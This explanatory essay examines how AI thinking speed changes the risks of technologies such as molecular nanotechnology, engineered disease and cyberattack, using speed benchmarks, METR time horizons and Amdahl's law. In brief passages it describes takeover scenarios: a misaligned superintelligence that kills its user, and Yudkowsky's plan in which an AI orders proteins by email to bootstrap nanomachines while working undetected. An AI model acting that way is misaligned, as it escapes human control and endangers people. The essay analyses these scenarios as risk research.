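# How the speed of AI cognition changes the risks of dangerous technologies

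## Fast minds and hazardous technologies: the background

AI systems may come to think many times faster than people, which could make technologies capable of killing on a large scale either safer or more dangerous. Fast minds could develop defences sooner, such as vaccines, security patches and detectors. They could also develop everything else sooner, including weapons, and leave people no time to step in when something went wrong. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) describes both kinds of effect. Japan's earthquake warning system can stop trains before the shaking reaches them because detection, transmission and reaction are now fast enough. But speed can also lead to an offensive technology being invented before any defence to it exists, and people may lose control of a process that changes faster than they can track.

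Sandberg also points out that if everything sped up equally, nothing would change. The effect depends on which things speed up relative to others. Faster vaccine design helps a great deal if epidemics keep arriving at their old pace, but less if somebody is designing pathogens on the same hardware.

Cognitive speed is how much thinking a mind or system completes per unit of clock time. The speed-up factor is the ratio of an AI system's cognitive speed to a person's on the same work. If a system takes one hour to finish an analysis that would take a person a hundred hours, its speed-up factor is 100 for that analysis, but the factor may be quite different for other work.

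Much of the writing on this question concerns existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the category to separate such outcomes from disasters that humanity could recover from. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) does not count a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as an existential catastrophe, however terrible it would be for the cities hit. Some people feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, so the paper classes the test as an existential risk, even though physicists now know that it could not have done so. For Bostrom, a risk exists whenever people cannot rule the outcome out with the knowledge they have, and this matters when assessing technologies that have not been built yet.

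### Faster, better or more numerous

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. This usage follows Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014), which, according to the notes of an online *Superintelligence Reading Group*, defines the term as any intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest. Bostrom distinguishes three kinds, which the same group summarised in *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and adding members or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. The usual analogy is with other animals, such as a dog, which would not learn algebra even if it had a thousand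 years.

Bostrom's simplest example of the first form is a software copy of a human brain running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his description, in which a copy running at 10,000 times the speed of a brain reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. To the copy, the outside world seems to slow almost to a stop. At 10,000 times, Bostrom writes, a dropped teacup would seem to take several hours to reach the carpet. His figure is a little high, since a one-metre fall lasts just under half a second, or about 75 minutes for the fast mind. By the time the cup landed, the friend who dropped it would have barely begun to react.

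A thousand ordinary researchers and one researcher working a thousand times faster put in the same hours of thought, but their results can differ a great deal. Sandberg explains why with two calculations. One processor needs 999 additions in a row to add up a thousand numbers, while enough processors working in parallel can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. But when calculating the paths of three bodies that pull on one another by gravity, each step needs the result of the step before, so only a faster processor can finish sooner. Most real work mixes the two, and the longest chain of dependent steps sets a minimum time however many workers join in.

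Groups also lose time to communication. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of searching for a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner. Groups bring more varied knowledge to a problem, although a single fast system could try varied approaches one after another. For hazardous technologies, the difference between a fast mind and a large group matters most in an emergency, because a large staff working at human speed might produce more than one fast mind over a year and still lose to it in a contest that lasts a minute.

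Bostrom argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually develop the others, so all of them could in the end do the same things, at least indirectly. That makes it hard to say how much of the danger people attribute to superintelligence is due to speed. A scenario in which an AI system invents a weapon no human could have conceived is mainly about the quality of the system's thinking, even if it also works fast.

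Speed also does not determine what a system is trying to do. An AI system is aligned if it pursues the aims its developers or users intend. In an early example of misalignment, Bostrom described a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The hopeful answer to the opening question assumes aligned systems, because a defence designed by a system with other aims may not protect anyone. Alignment alone is not enough, because a system that faithfully serves its user will help make a weapon if the user wants one and nothing else restrains it.

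### Machines that build with molecules

The oldest worked-out example of a fast mind with a dangerous technology involves molecular nanotechnology, which would use machines to build objects by placing atoms or molecules precisely. These machines are still only proposed, and "nanotechnology" now mostly refers to things such as fine particles, coatings and new materials. Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2014) that he was concerned about the molecular machines, and that the risks from the other kinds of nanotechnology are most likely not catastrophic.

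K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who did most to develop the idea, first described a device called an assembler. It has a robot arm and a reader that takes instructions from a tape. Conveyors bring small groups of atoms, the arm moves each group into place, and a chemical reaction bonds it to the unfinished structure. Drexler expected the work to go quickly, for reasons quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a reference book on machines that copy themselves. Some enzymes process almost a million molecules a second without conveyors, and an assembler's arm, about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, could swing back and forth far more often.

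An assembler that could build most things could presumably build another assembler. It would then be a replicator, a machine or organism that copies itself using materials around it. Bacteria are replicators, and Drexler thought artificial ones might outcompete them. In a passage quoted in *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, he compared this to how early transistor computers beat the best vacuum-tube machines because transistors were better components. In the worst case, popularly called "grey goo", tiny replicators would outcompete living things and consume the Earth's resources to make more of themselves.

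Much of the alarm comes from how quickly machines that copy themselves could multiply. Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) proposed production systems that could double their own stock in under 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. At that rate, one kilogram of machinery would become about 400 kilograms after a day and 160 tonnes after two, as long as energy and raw material lasted. A machine that needs purified ingredients would stop copying itself when they ran out.

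Drexler moved away from the free-roaming assembler. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his first book, Drexler (2006) wrote that further study had shown tiny self-replicating machines to be needlessly complex and inefficient. He proposed nanofactories instead, which are desktop-sized or larger machines that turn simple chemicals into finished products. A ten-kilogram factory would produce ten kilograms of goods in hours or less. He blamed the grey goo story on a misreading of the original book, where he had explained that sensibly designed replicators would need specially prepared materials and so be harmless. Nanofactories remove most of the worry about runaway copying, but a factory that can make laptops and more factories can presumably make weapons too.

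General-purpose assemblers and nanofactories do not exist, and scientists dispute whether anyone could build them. In 2015 Drexler told Open Philanthropy that the hard, dry kind of fabrication his nanofactories require was not yet possible (*A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015*). The physicist Philip Moriarty, in a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2014), considered general-purpose nanofactories very far off.

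### Accident and misuse

A disaster with replicators could be accidental or deliberate. Bostrom ranked ways intelligent life could suddenly go extinct, roughly by how likely he thought they were. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and accidental misuse sixth, below nuclear war, badly programmed superintelligence and engineered disease. He offered the ranking as a starting point for discussion and gave no numerical probabilities.

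Accidents rank so low because careful engineers have many ways to prevent them. They can avoid self-replication, or make the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature. They can also keep the machines in sealed containers and design them so that almost any copying error stops them working. Drexler went further in his conversations with the foundation, saying that grey goo could not happen by accident and would require deliberate design.

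None of these precautions works against a person who wants the replicators to spread, since that person will leave them out. The proposed defence against such a person is an active shield, a permanent planet-wide system that detects and destroys hostile replicators. Bostrom judged that a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to develop than an effective shield. If so, the weapon will probably come first, and the world will go through a period of vulnerability, the time between a dangerous technology's arrival and the deployment of an adequate defence. Some writers have hoped that the world could avoid this period if superintelligence were developed before nanotechnology.

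Accidents and misuse become harder to tell apart once armies get involved. Bostrom compared nanotechnology with nuclear technology. Engineers could in principle have confined nuclear technology to reactors, which cannot destroy the planet. In practice, states built large arsenals and kept them on hair-trigger alert, which created a risk of accidental war. Nanotechnology built for military purposes could lose its safety features in the same way.

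A fast AI system could check a design for the copying errors that cause accidents, help an attacker leave out the safeguards, or work on the shield. If it is misaligned, it could be the attacker.

### How the two ideas came together

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) discussed replicators and thinking machines as connected dangers. It separates technical AI, which deals with the physical world and does engineering, from social AI, which deals with people. A system could therefore design hardware superbly without being able to hold a conversation. Drexler expected assemblers to make computing hardware so small and quick that design systems running on it could think about a million times faster than a human brain. Assemblers would build the fast hardware, and the design systems would work out what assemblers should build next, so each technology would advance the other. The computer scientist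 Marvin Minsky drew part of the same connection in his foreword, where he suggested that people might one day assemble great numbers of molecular parts into intelligent machines.

The book's later chapter "Engines of Destruction" names both replicating assemblers and thinking machines as threats to people and to life on Earth. Drexler worried at least as much about what governments might do with such power, including to their own citizens, as about runaway machines. In the year the book appeared, he co-founded the Foresight Institute to promote the book's programme, which included avoiding harm from careless or malicious misuse, according to Foresight Institute's *Part I*. People who thought about advanced AI in the following decades therefore had a ready-made example of a hazardous technology, and an organisation that kept it under discussion.

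Nanotechnology also suits the argument unusually well. A fast mind operating a crane still has to wait for the crane to move. Sandberg notes that physical equipment responds sluggishly to a fast controller, and that the wait gets shorter as the equipment gets smaller. Bostrom similarly suggests in *Superintelligence* that a speed superintelligence might cope with its slow surroundings by being very tiny or by living in a virtual world. Molecular machines are about as small as machines can be, so they are the physical technology best able to keep pace with a mind running thousands of times faster than ours. This makes nanotechnology a clear illustration of what speed could do, but a somewhat biased one, because it leaves out the delays in building and moving things that might otherwise give people time to respond.

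*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still uses the example, discussing nanoscale engineering alongside minds that think at least 10,000 times faster than humans. It acknowledges that such minds would have to spend some time on physical tests. Some readers who take AI risk seriously have questioned the choice of example. In the forum post *For FAI*, a writer with some background in materials science complained that enthusiasts were glossing over the physics, and could not see why this one possible future got so much attention. The complaint is fair but limited. If molecular nanotechnology proves impossible, arguments that depend on its details fail, but the question about speed remains because other dangerous technologies already exist.

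Faster thinking seems to change production least for nuclear weapons. Bostrom observed that making them takes rare radioactive isotopes and large plants that are easy to identify. A faster designer would still need both. Speed matters more to the use of these weapons, because leaders may have only minutes to decide whether a warning of an attack is real.

Engineered disease is closer to Drexler's replicators because a virus copies itself without a factory. Accidental discoveries in this field can also enable misuse. Bostrom cites Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice and accidentally produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The work soon appeared in the open literature. A fast AI system could speed up the reading and design, but cells in a laboratory would still grow at their usual rate.

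Of the three cases, cyberattack is the one that the speed of AI cognition affects most directly. The weapon is software, copies of it cost almost nothing, and an AI system can write, test and launch it entirely on computers. The defender's patch is software too, but much of the delay in defending comes from people, who have to notice the attack, agree on a fix and install it on machines that others depend on.

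## How fast AI systems think and work

Arguments that AI could think very fast usually start with hardware. A human neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary computer processor runs at about two billion cycles a second (2 GHz), which is ten million times faster. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom counted this among the advantages of digital minds, along with signals that travel between components about two million times faster than between neurons. Some people have gone on to imagine AI systems doing ten million years of thinking in one year.

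One thought takes many operations, and a brain and a computer organise them very differently. The brain's roughly 86 billion neurons all work at once. A person can recognise a friend's face in about half a second. A neuron can fire at most 100 times in that time, so the brain must reach the answer in a hundred or so steps, with huge numbers of neurons taking part in each. A computer has far fewer working parts and has to reuse them many times. A language model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one token, the unit of text it reads and writes, which is about three-quarters of an English word. The computer also has to fetch the parameters from memory, which can take longer than the arithmetic.

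A rough calculation shows that AI's speed advantage over people is far smaller than the ten-million-fold hardware ratio. One of the strongest models of late 2026 writes about 100 tokens a second, so a 2 GHz chip runs through 20 million clock cycles per token. Any figure for people is little more than a guess, but a commenter on the forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* recalled that *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, put human thought at 10 to 20 tokens a second. If that is right, the model is five to ten times faster than a person, and no plausible correction to the human figure would raise that to ten million. The hardware ratio is better evidence that machines have room to get faster than of how fast they are now.

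### Four measures of speed

A "fast" AI system may be one that starts answering quickly, produces a lot of output per second, finishes whole tasks quickly, or gets through a lot of work by running as many copies. A system can be fast in one of these ways and slow in another.

In November 2026, a benchmarking company timed Claude Fable 5.2, the leading public model from the AI company Anthropic, at its maximum effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model took almost four minutes to begin its answer, then wrote 103 tokens a second. The model spends most of that delay writing out its reasoning. If it reasons as fast as it answers, it writes about 18,000 words in those four minutes. A person might answer an easy question before the model had started, but would need about two hours to say that many words aloud.

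Other models are much faster. In mid-2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* listed a response time of 0.35 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, and an output speed of 939 tokens a second for Mercury 2. Neither was among the most capable models. A defender who needs a decision within a second may therefore have to rely on a weaker system than the one an attacker used to plan the attack over several days.

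Customers can also pay for more speed. Fable 5.2 writes up to 30% faster than the previous version, and a fast mode raises the rate by up to 2.5 times at double the price per token, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). Two customers using the same model can thus have systems with different cognitive speeds. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), treats processing speed as only partly cognitive because it depends on the hardware and the network as well as the system's thinking strategy. The framework still recommends measuring it, since a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. A speed-up factor therefore describes a model together with the machines that run it.

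### Time to finish a task

Most of the dangers in question depend on when an AI system finishes its work. Fable 5.2 at maximum effort took an average of 44 minutes per task in Artificial Analysis's general test of ability. It ranked first of 74 models on that test and 72nd of 73 for speed. It writes quickly but takes a long time to finish because it writes so much. Artificial Analysis counted 275 million tokens from Fable 5.2 during the test, compared with about 73 million from the median model.

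Those figures compare models with one another. The best source for comparing models with skilled people is METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the same tasks as AI agents, which are models set up to carry out work with tools. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. METR gives no exact ratio, because an agent's time depends heavily on who is running the model and how. Agents are faster in large part because they take fewer actions. An agent can often write a program in one go, while a person would write a bit, test it, and look something up. Much of the agents' apparent speed therefore comes from skill or knowledge, which a faster chip would not provide.

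"Several times" probably overstates the agents' speed advantage somewhat, because it leaves out the tasks they failed. The people were also new to each task, and METR thinks this likely made its human times too long. The gap would be smaller with people who already knew the project.

Failure matters more as the work gets messier. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that the research organisation Epoch AI needed for its own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A bad design produced in ten minutes has no speed-up factor, because the work has not been done. If a person then repairs the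 design, the total time should include the repairs.

Human involvement also reduces any gain. In a pilot experiment described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, so it was about 1.8 times as fast. The experiment measures how much a better model helps on a single task when a person still directs the work. Both groups had AI help, so it does not show how either would compare with unaided people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) separately estimated the pace of AI research as a whole.

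### Amodei's estimate of 10 to 100 times

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a widely quoted figure for the speed of future systems in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Repeating a description from an earlier essay, he defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer. Millions of copies could run at once, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. This range is part of his definition, and he did not present it as a measurement. He thought such a system might be one or two years away, or considerably further.

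He qualified this, saying that the system may have to wait for the physical world or for the software it uses. Software delays alone can greatly reduce the gain in speed. Suppose a programmer spends 50 minutes writing a change and 10 minutes waiting for automatic tests to run. An AI system that writes 50 times faster finishes the writing in one minute, but the tests still take 10. The whole job goes from 60 minutes to 11, so it is only about five and a half times faster.

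Amodei is not entirely consistent about the number. Later in the essay he writes that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans, then imagines a population of them taking ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. Those figures may refer to different things, such as raw output and useful decisions. The ratio varies similarly for Fable 5.2, whose 103 tokens a second is five to ten times the guessed speed of human thought, about 30 times the speed of ordinary speech, and more than 100 times the speed of an average typist. Measured by output, present systems already cover Amodei's whole range, but METR's "several times" for whole tasks falls below it.

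### What a time horizon measures

METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, describes how hard a task an AI agent can manage, though people often mistake it for a measure of speed. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, has a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, which means that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. The figure does not measure how long the model works before it stops or how long it takes to finish a task. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America noted that METR's update that month added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones.

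To find a time horizon, METR first estimates how long each task takes a person, usually by averaging the times of the people who succeeded. It then runs the AI agent on each task several times and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The calculation doesn't include the agent's running time, so a model that needs ten minutes for a two-hour task could have the same horizon as one that needs a whole day.

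Time horizons use the time a task takes humans as a proxy for its difficulty, but the relationship is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that took humans about two minutes and tasks that took them 30, but it rose steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

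The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) finds that a systematic error in them as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which the horizons double hardly changed under any of the variations tested. That is reassuring for anyone following the trend, but less so for anyone calculating a speed-up factor, which is the human time divided by the AI time. If the human times are wrong by a factor of two, the speed-up factor is too.

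### Converting clock time into thinking time

Multiplying clock time by an AI system's speed-up factor gives what writers call subjective time, the time a person would need to do the same amount of thinking. The term implies nothing about whether the system experiences anything.

| Clock time | At 10 times human speed | At 50 times | At 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
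| One night (8 hours) | 3.3 days | 17 days | 33 days |
| A 30-day consultation | 10 months | 4.1 years | 8.2 years |
| One year | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |

Suppose a government gives the public 30 days to comment on a proposed rule for dangerous biological research. An AI system running at 50 times human speed would fit 1,500 days of thinking, or a little over four years, into that period. Because the system does not sleep, those days add up to 36,000 hours of thinking. A full-time employee working 2,000 hours a year would need 18 years to do the same amount.

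But the system would receive only 30 days of news. If an official took two days to answer its question, it would wait more than three subjective months. It would also need to be able to work productively for that long. In May 2026 METR warned that its time-horizon measurements were unreliable above 16 hours, and 36,000 hours is more than two thousand times that. An agent that can't stay on track in a long project gains little from having years to spend on it. A fast system with a short time horizon is better suited to doing many separate jobs during the consultation, such as checking every submission against the research it cites.

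### A century of work in four days

The largest published example of AI systems working in parallel is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit. AI agents proved that it can when a smooth force pushes the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had around 10,000 agents running at once and took about 88 hours from the first launch. Multiplying these gives 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous running by one agent. The true total is probably lower, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems during the run.

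A person who worked for a hundred years could build each year on everything learned before, whereas no line of reasoning in OpenAI's run could last longer than 88 hours, however many agents shared it. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on the problem, or 13 million each. A person thinking at 10 to 20 tokens a second would need one to two weeks without a break to match one agent's share. So the run was closer to 10,000 people thinking for a week or two, with some ability to talk to one another, than to one person thinking for a century.

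The agents communicated fairly little, sending 2.7 million messages in total, or about three an hour each. OpenAI's staff did some of the coordination. They gave different groups different versions of the problem, encouraged them to try a variety of approaches, and later used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. With so many agents working at once, many presumably followed ideas that led nowhere or that others had already tried. METR also distinguishes the total amount of work from the length of a task. It counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could split the work.

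The ratio of 90 years to 88 hours is also not a speed-up factor, because mathematicians did not work on the problem continuously for 90 years and the agents started from what those mathematicians had found. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the method to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown by 2023 that a related set of equations, the Euler equations for fluids without friction, could break down under a less smooth force. The main remaining step was to get the same effect with a smooth force.

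Parallel work still saved a great deal of time. If the search had divided perfectly, 1,000 agents would have needed about five weeks to do the same number of agent-hours. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, Quanta Magazine reported. That money bought an earlier answer, but spending more would not have kept shortening the wait in proportion, because some of the work was done in sequence. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a version of the Euler problem, and OpenAI gave their solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Another model then needed 17 hours to put the Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer could check, which it could not start until the proof was found.

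## From faster thinking to faster invention

The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem could do nearly all the work on computers because it was mathematics. Most dangerous technologies also require people to order materials, build equipment, run tests and wait for the results. Faster thinking alone does not shorten those steps, so how much sooner a weapon or a defence arrives depends on how much of the project is thinking.

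### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a formula for this kind of problem. Gene Amdahl put it forward in 1967, and engineers use it to work out why adding processors to a computer brings smaller and smaller gains. The same arithmetic works for a research project. Let p be the share of the project's original time that goes into thinking, and let s be the speed-up factor for that thinking. The whole project then runs S times faster, where

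S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The denominator is the new length of the project as a fraction of the old one. The time spent thinking shrinks from p to p/s, while the time spent on everything else stays at 1 − p.

If a ten-year project is 80% thinking and the thinking runs 1,000 times faster, eight years shrink to about three days. The other two years remain, so the project runs about five times faster. If the project were 99% thinking, it would take about 40 days, which is 91 times faster.

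| Share of the project that is thinking | Gain if thinking is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

If a ten-year project is 80% thinking, making the thinking ten times faster cuts the total to less than three years. Making it another hundred times faster saves only about nine more months. After that, an inventor gains far more by reducing the physical work than by thinking faster.

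The formula assumes a fixed plan, but a fast thinker would probably change it. If thinking takes almost no time, a designer can do an enormous calculation to save a month in the laboratory, or plan the next test while the current one runs. Both would raise the gain above the figures in the table. But thinking cannot always replace a measurement, and Sandberg warns that fast decisions based on little data may be no better than slow ones. Much of the disagreement about AI and invention is about how much physical work thinking can replace.

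### Waiting for machines to move

A fast controller also has to wait every time it moves something, and Sandberg gives a formula for the shortest possible wait. A command has to reach the far end of a device of size L, and a signal has to come back, which makes a distance of 2L. At signal speed v, the round trip takes 2L/v seconds. A processor running at f cycles a second gets through (2L/v)·f cycles in that time. (The printed paper has f below the line, which would mean that faster processors wait for fewer cycles, but the units require it above.)

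For a robot arm one metre long, with signals travelling at two-thirds of the speed of light and a 2 GHz processor, the formula gives a wait of only 20 cycles. But it leaves out the time the arm takes to move, which for many machines is roughly proportional to their size. If a human-sized arm needs half a second to swing, the processor waits for a billion cycles. The arm of Drexler's proposed assembler would be about fifty million times shorter, so by the same scaling it would swing in ten billionths of a second, or 20 cycles, and a mind controlling it could act almost as fast as it could decide.

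An experimenter with a faint signal also has to wait for enough of it to arrive, however quickly a computer can analyse it. If a detector receives 1,000 photons (particles of light) a second and takes a million readings a second, at least 99.9% of its readings will contain nothing.

Small machines therefore suit a fast mind well once they exist. But whoever tries to invent the first assembler has to use microscopes and samples of ordinary size, and wait for suppliers who deliver at ordinary speed.

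### Nanotechnology by mail order

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, has described how a superintelligence might get around these delays. A commenter on the forum post *diamondoid bacteria nanobots* quotes an early version, from about 2013 or before. In it, the system works out how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, which send back the proteins. When mixed, the proteins form something like an artificial version of a ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. The system uses sound to control this artificial ribosome, which makes a second generation of machines. Those make a third, which makes molecular machinery out of diamond-like material. If every stage worked the first time, the sequence might take days, mostly spent waiting for the proteins to arrive.

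The first step has become much easier since then. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that laboratory methods would have needed about 80 years to match what AlphaFold did in one year. They add that a predicted structure does not fully reveal what a protein does. Designing proteins that assemble into a working machine is even harder.

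titotal (2023), a pseudonymous physicist who simulates nanoscale materials, replied in detail to the later stages in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*. The reply examined scientists' attempts to build with diamond atom by atom. The main attempt was the Nanofactory Collaboration, whose leading figures from the early 2000s were Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle. They hoped to assemble complex structures in large numbers by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, all the publications on the project's list were theoretical or computational.

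One of those papers simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool that small cannot grip the atoms and let go, because friction as we know it does not exist at that scale. It has to form a chemical bond with them, and the bond has to break at the right moment. In the simulation, the atoms attached to the surface easily, but they tended to come away with the tool when it pulled back. A tool with a germanium tip failed four times out of five, and one with a silicon tip failed every time. In a later, more advanced simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe. Two careful simulations had disagreed, and the obvious way to settle the question was to test the tool physically.

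Philip Moriarty and his team at the University of Nottingham began trying to place atoms on diamond in 2008. After ten months, they had only a few poor images of its surface. Whenever the microscope's tip lost its atomic structure, they had to move it to a metal sample, restore it there and bring it back to the diamond. Without good images, they could not have told whether they had placed an atom. They switched to silicon, which is much easier to work with, and operated a tiny mechanical switch. Years of calculations about the best tool for diamond had not revealed the problem with the microscope tips.

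From this history, titotal guessed that molecular nanotechnology was at least 60 years away at the 2023 rate of research, if it was possible at all. AI would help, but people would still have to order parts, prepare samples, maintain the equipment and work out what had gone wrong. Good simulations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer.

However, titotal considered only the next decade or so and assumed that there would be no intelligence explosion, meaning rapid AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. Commenters on the post objected that this left out the systems Yudkowsky was worried about. One replied that an AI system that could work undetected would be willing to wait weeks or even months for a simulation, and that people could apply almost unlimited AI labour to any theoretical problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue more generally that if experiments are holding research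 back, it would be worth using the equivalent of millions of years of human labour to choose the most useful ones and analyse the results. Laboratories could also run many experiments at once, with people carrying them out at first and robots doing so later.

How much this helps depends on whether the experiments depend on one another's results. If a project requires 200 tests of one week each, a single laboratory doing them in order would take nearly four years. Twenty laboratories could finish in ten weeks if the tests were independent, but would still take nearly four years if each test depended on the one before. Moriarty's project involved both kinds of work. Separate teams could have tried diamond and silicon at the same time, which would have saved most of the ten months, but nobody could use a damaged tip until somebody had repaired it. A better experimenter might also learn enough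 from each test to need fewer of them, which is probably the strongest reason to expect a superintelligence to beat titotal's estimate by a wide margin. But cutting 60 years to days would require almost everything to work the first time.

A large robotic laboratory would speed up invention, but titotal points out that somebody would have to build it first, without nanotechnology. Some physical limits would remain even with such a laboratory. The forum post *grey goo is unlikely* gives the example of iron, which is often scarce enough to limit the growth of algae and bacteria. A shortage of rare materials could limit artificial replicators in the same way.

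An attacker may not need diamond. One commenter on titotal's post suggested that heavily engineered bacteria could do as much harm. Another replied that people who swap one mechanism for another after the first fails should become at least somewhat less confident in their conclusion. That seems right, but only for conclusions that depended on the diamond machines. Engineered bacteria are modified from organisms that already replicate, so the failed diamond experiments are weak evidence about them.

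By 2023 the most encouraging results in nanotechnology were coming from chemistry and biology. titotal describes a molecular arm, made by a British team, that picks up another molecule, moves it and sets it down when the acidity of the solution changes. Another team used a device made of folded DNA against tumours in mice. Work on building with diamond had nearly vanished from the scientific literature after 2013, although a commenter knew of two or three private companies still pursuing it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) still listed large-scale atom-by-atom manufacturing among the technologies that advanced AI might bring forward by years or decades.

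### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI would more likely than not lead to a hundred years of progress across technology as a whole, at the rate of the last century, in ten years or less. Those years would begin soon after AI systems became able to do as much research thinking as all human researchers combined.

Their argument starts with growth rates. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025, larger training runs and better algorithms were raising the effective computing power behind the best AI models more than tenfold a year. They treat this as roughly equivalent to needing a tenth of the computing power to run a model of a given ability. The computing power available for running models was also growing, by about 2.5 times a year. Multiplying ten by 2.5 gives a 25-fold yearly increase in the number of AI researchers.

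They expect this growth to slow down. In their conservative case, AI research effort grows fivefold a year in the decade after it matches human effort, or about ten million times in total. (A later passage in the paper has ten billion, which does not fit a fivefold rate.)

Technology would not advance ten million times faster. Researchers who work at the same time often duplicate one another's work, and discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones run out. The authors use a formula from growth economics that allows for both:

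growth rate of technology = α × R^0.75 / A^2.4

Here R is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. For technology to advance ten times faster straight away, research effort has to rise by a factor of about 21.5, because 21.5^0.75 is about 10. It then has to keep growing by 40% a year, ten times the usual 4%, because each discovery makes the next one harder. Ten years of that growth multiplies research effort by about another 29, so the total increase is a factor of a little over 620.

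MacAskill and Moorhouse round this up to 1,000, then multiply by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which gives 10,000. Their conservative case is still a thousand times that figure.

The tenfold allowance for physical work is the weakest part of the estimate. It comes from a model in which more thinking can always partly make up for missing equipment. Under Amdahl's law, by contrast, any work that must stay physical limits how much faster the project can go. If that is a fifth of the work, even ten million times as much thinking makes the project only about five times faster.

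In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a less favourable model, which they credit to Phil Trammell, in which a growing population of AI researchers gradually runs out of useful things to do in parallel. Ten million times the research effort then raises the pace of progress about 13-fold, even if ideas never get harder to find. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear on those assumptions. Because the pace would build up gradually, it would average about seven times the old rate over the ten years, giving about 70 years of progress.

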